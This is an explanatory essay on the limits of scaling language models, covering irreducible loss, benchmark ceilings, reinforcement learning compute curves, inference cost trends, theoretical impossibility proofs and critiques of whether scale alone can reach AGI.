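Suppose a sentence continues with one word nine times out of ten and with another word the rest of the time. The entropy is 0.33. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an average penalty of 0.69. The difference, 0.37, is its reducible loss, which disappears only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Nothing can remove the other 0.33, because the rarer word sometimes comes next.

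Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the classic estimate for English in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he calculated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who has seen the previous 100. At about four characters per token, that is a loss of 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. The two published fits of the Chinchilla formula give floors of 1.69 and 1.82, near the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is rough because Shannon used only letters and spaces, and models can use far more than 100 characters of context.

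The fitted floor may also differ from the true entropy. The constant E includes any loss that did not shrink over the range of the experiments, even loss that a better network design would remove. Entropy also depends on how much context the model has. A file of code is easier to predict given the rest of the project, so a longer context can lower the floor.

Reaching the floor is different from matching a person. If a page prints the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes, a model can predict the primes only by factorising the product, which the writer never had to do. Much of the uncertainty in text is also about wording, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, and has little to do with ability. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the value of E about how capable a model could become.

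### Whether gains near the floor are worth more

In the post that accompanied OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki claims that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. He offers no separate evidence for this. It would be true if ability depended on the percentage of the reducible loss that a model removes. For example, if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, a fall from 0.91 to 0.90 removes 3 percent of the reducible loss, and a fall from 0.71 to 0.70 removes 9 percent.

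The effect is larger in Michaud's theory of skills, where the number of skills a model has is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, the later fall adds about 25 times as many new skills as the earlier one, but these skills are also rarer. Pachocki's claim holds only if rare skills are valuable. Proving a new theorem is, but some rare skills will be more like remembering the population of an obscure village.

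Some indirect evidence supports him. Within a family of models, as the logarithm of compute increases, Ruan's general factor rises in nearly a straight line and the logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line. Together, these relations mean that removing a given percentage of the reducible loss always produces the same gain in ability, so a fixed fall in loss produces a larger gain near the floor. However, the models in that study were probably not close to the floor. The relation also implies that ability would not rise faster per unit of compute, since each tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as the one before.

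A better test would score base models, which have had no post-training, on a fixed set of hard tasks, using a scale with no maximum. If Pachocki is right, each 0.01 drop in loss should raise scores more as the loss gets lower.

Branwen has described another limit, which a model can reach while its loss is still well above the floor. Larger models learn more from each example, but once a model learns everything an example can teach, making it larger no longer helps in this way. Further progress then needs more examples and follows a slower curve. The Kaplan group's fits implied such a switch. They predicted that ten times the compute would cut loss by 11 percent, but the extra text used with that compute could support a cut of only about 6 percent, however large the model.

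The Chinchilla study removed this conflict, because its rule increases text as fast as model size. Branwen's argument still holds when developers run out of new text, since the data term then keeps even an ideal learner's loss above the entropy. As a remedy, he suggested having a small model discard passages that are too easy to predict. Such a filter also needs to reject random noise, which is hard to predict, but a model learns nothing from it.

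### The maximum score on a test

A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it has to flatten even if ability keeps growing. In the table, each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7.

| Steps of ability | Score | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point |

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) treats this kind of flattening as a limit on language models. He extrapolates scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with an S-shaped curve anchored to two models. The curve passes 90 percent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95 percent. Ten times the compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla uses 90 percent as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely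 AI that can reason and learn as people do, and concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to reach it.

The gains in the table shrink because the forecast uses an S-curve, which flattens near the top even when ability grows steadily, as it does here. The inputs are also doubtful. Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but that is the Chinchilla exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is 0.15 to 0.18. He also puts the training compute of Llama 3 70B, one of the two anchors, at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 6.3 × 10²⁴. With that correction, the two anchors differ in compute by a factor of 1.6 instead of 10, which is far too narrow a range to support the forecast.

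A plateau well below the maximum score is more informative than one near it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, looked for tests on which the five best models have nearly the same score. Among these tests, the best score was close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tests. Models may have reached a real limit in writing, but the same pattern would appear if graders disagreed about what good writing is.

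### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on measuring them. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They kept back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct answers followed an S-curve, written here with different letters from theirs:

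R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (h/C)^b)

R₀ is the share at the start, M is the ceiling, h is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. In the study's best recipe, b was about 2. A run with that value makes half its gain by h, 80 percent by 2h, 94 percent by 4h and 99 percent by 10h.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. This is good evidence that such runs can be predictable, although the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

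The ceiling moved when the team changed the method. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches and longer chains of thought also raised it, though both slowed early progress. A much larger model passed the small one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling is therefore the limit of one model trained in one way on one set of problems, and a developer who reaches it can still change any of these.

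A good fit to early training results does not show whether such a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two training runs. Both fits described the first 200 steps almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

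### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or makes it use existing abilities more often. They can test this by comparing a model's success rate on a single attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. Its average on a single attempt is 25.5 percent, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45 percent, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

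Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on several mathematics tests, but not on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. There, training on mathematics raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. The trained model used fewer approaches per question than the base model (2.66 versus 3.24 on average), but 12.7 percent of its answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have found these approaches. In their theory, both widening and narrowing come from changes in how often a model chooses strategies it already has.

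### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how much additional computation improves their scores. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, using a hundred times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training. The later chart for o3 shows roughly the same slope.

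Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that using 100 times the pretraining compute, about the step between successive GPT generations, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the computation per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation per answer does, the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

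The early gains still required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning began as about 1 percent of training compute. Increasing it tenfold raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggests they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that developers might get one or two more jumps in reasoning from scaling up reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

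Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that the estimate depends on a few points read from charts, and that better methods can steepen the curve. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. Their curves also show that the compute needed depends heavily on the setting. With b = 2, a run goes from 20 to 80 percent of its total gain with only four times the compute. This measures progress towards one run's ceiling, so it does not contradict Ord's figure of 10,000, but it makes that figure a poor guide to reinforcement learning in general.

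Ord's cost arithmetic is more reliable than his exchange rate. Developers can't repeat a millionfold increase that began from almost nothing. But he also wrote that pretraining had stalled and that longer reasoning was the only way left to turn compute into progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again a few months later.

### More computation for each answer

Computation at the time of use must grow exponentially to bring steady gains. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured this by giving four AI agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks and rating their solutions with Elo, the chess rating system. Elo has no maximum, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The solutions kept improving over the whole range.

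The simplest way to use more tokens is to make many independent attempts and keep the best. Each tenfold increase in attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points, because an agent that makes 10n attempts will have the best result 10 times out of 11 against an agent that makes n. An agent that builds on its earlier work can do better at first, but its gains shrank in the later part of the range. Beyond a certain point, starting several new sessions improves the result more than continuing an old one. Independent attempts also cannot help if the chance of success is zero or if nobody can recognise the best answer.

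In a forum discussion with Tremlett, Ord argues that no such gains can continue indefinitely because their inputs cannot grow exponentially forever. He adds that growing inputs may hide basic weaknesses in how models learn.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given ability falls fast, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. One OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27 percent of FrontierMath correctly in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an answer that is 100 times too expensive today will become affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. Falling costs make longer reasoning more affordable, but they do not change how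 much computation the next improvement takes.

### What mathematical proofs rule out

Some researchers claim to have proved that language models have limits no amount of training can remove. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) begin *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* with a method called diagonalisation. They make numbered lists of all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

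The argument is valid, but the correct answers are chosen to make the models fail. It applies to every computer program and does not show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or law. A further theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but its published proof guarantees only one, because the rule it uses, k mod (k + 1), always equals k. A rule that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

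The next argument uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that always answers this question with yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. Those cases can still be rare. Infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a billion, but they are only one in every billion. A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer.

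The results about memory matter more in practice. A model of finite size can store only a limited number of facts, and it cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, from general patterns. A larger model can store more of these facts, but never all of them. A model that can look facts up avoids much of this problem.

Majumdar points out that such proofs show that failures must exist without showing how many to expect. He proposes a measure for each task instead:

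R\* = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are eight equally likely answers and the prompt rules out six, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so R\*, the fraction removed, is two thirds. No model can exceed this ceiling using the prompt alone, but adding a document that settles which of the two remaining answers is right raises it to 1. The ceiling is already 1 for formal proofs and fully specified programs, but it stays below 1 for creative writing because the desired output depends on taste.

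This result is more useful, but it only limits how well a model can reproduce a particular output. A poet can't predict another poet's next poem either, but may still write a better one. Majumdar allows for this in programming by accepting any program that passes the tests. If he accepted any story that readers liked, the ceiling for fiction would rise too. None of these proofs rules out models surpassing people at mathematics, programming or scientific research.

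### Whether scale alone is enough

The remaining objections apply to scaling as a whole. In mid-2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They pointed out that scaling laws describe the loss, and that no law guarantees new abilities. Models might be able to do only the tasks represented in their training text, in which case more text would eventually stop helping. Trends also end without warning. Processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds both rose for decades, then levelled off when further increases stopped being worthwhile.

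Later results count against part of this argument. One suggestion was that developers might already have reached the end of scaling, but OpenAI's loss has since fallen a long way. Part of the evidence was poor results on tests of unfamiliar tasks, but Ord's charts show OpenAI's reasoning models improving steeply on one such test, ARC-AGI-1, as they used more computation. Pachocki reports that a model has solved open mathematics problems, whose solutions could not have been in its training text. That refutes the strong claim that models only repeat tasks they have seen, though the solutions may combine known techniques. The warning about sudden plateaus still stands, because past progress cannot rule them out.

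The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall because better prediction is not the same as understanding. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Progress since 2022 refutes the claim that abilities had stopped improving. His proposal is harder to judge, because many models now use calculators and run programs, which are systems of symbols and rules, and their success could support either his view or his critics'.

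Small new models often beat much larger old ones, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that size has therefore become a poor guide to performance. This is a good reason not to equate progress with size, but the new models also benefit from several years of better methods. When Khatri and colleagues used the same recipe for a smaller and a larger model, the larger one did far better.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said people would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". The development of reasoning models supports Sutskever's emphasis on research. OpenAI credits both research and compute for the renewed fall in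 its loss, so that fall does not settle whether he is right. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models may reach AGI before any alternative does.

LeCun's statement is only about scaling, so today's models can't refute it, because developers have also added reinforcement learning, tools and new methods. His deeper objection is that language models learn inefficiently and mostly from text. Other AI systems also need far more practice than people do. For example, the driving system in Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every word or pixel, and that learn from the results of their own actions. A robot using an early version from Meta moved objects it had not seen before, but this is a long way from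 general ability.

Nobody has yet tested LeCun's objection properly, because most benchmarks measure what a model can do after training, not how much experience it needed. Researchers could give successive models a job absent from their training data and count the hours of practice each needs to reach a professional standard. His objection would weaken if that number fell steadily as models grew. But if it stayed high while scores on familiar tasks kept rising, more training of the present kind would not be solving the problem he describes.
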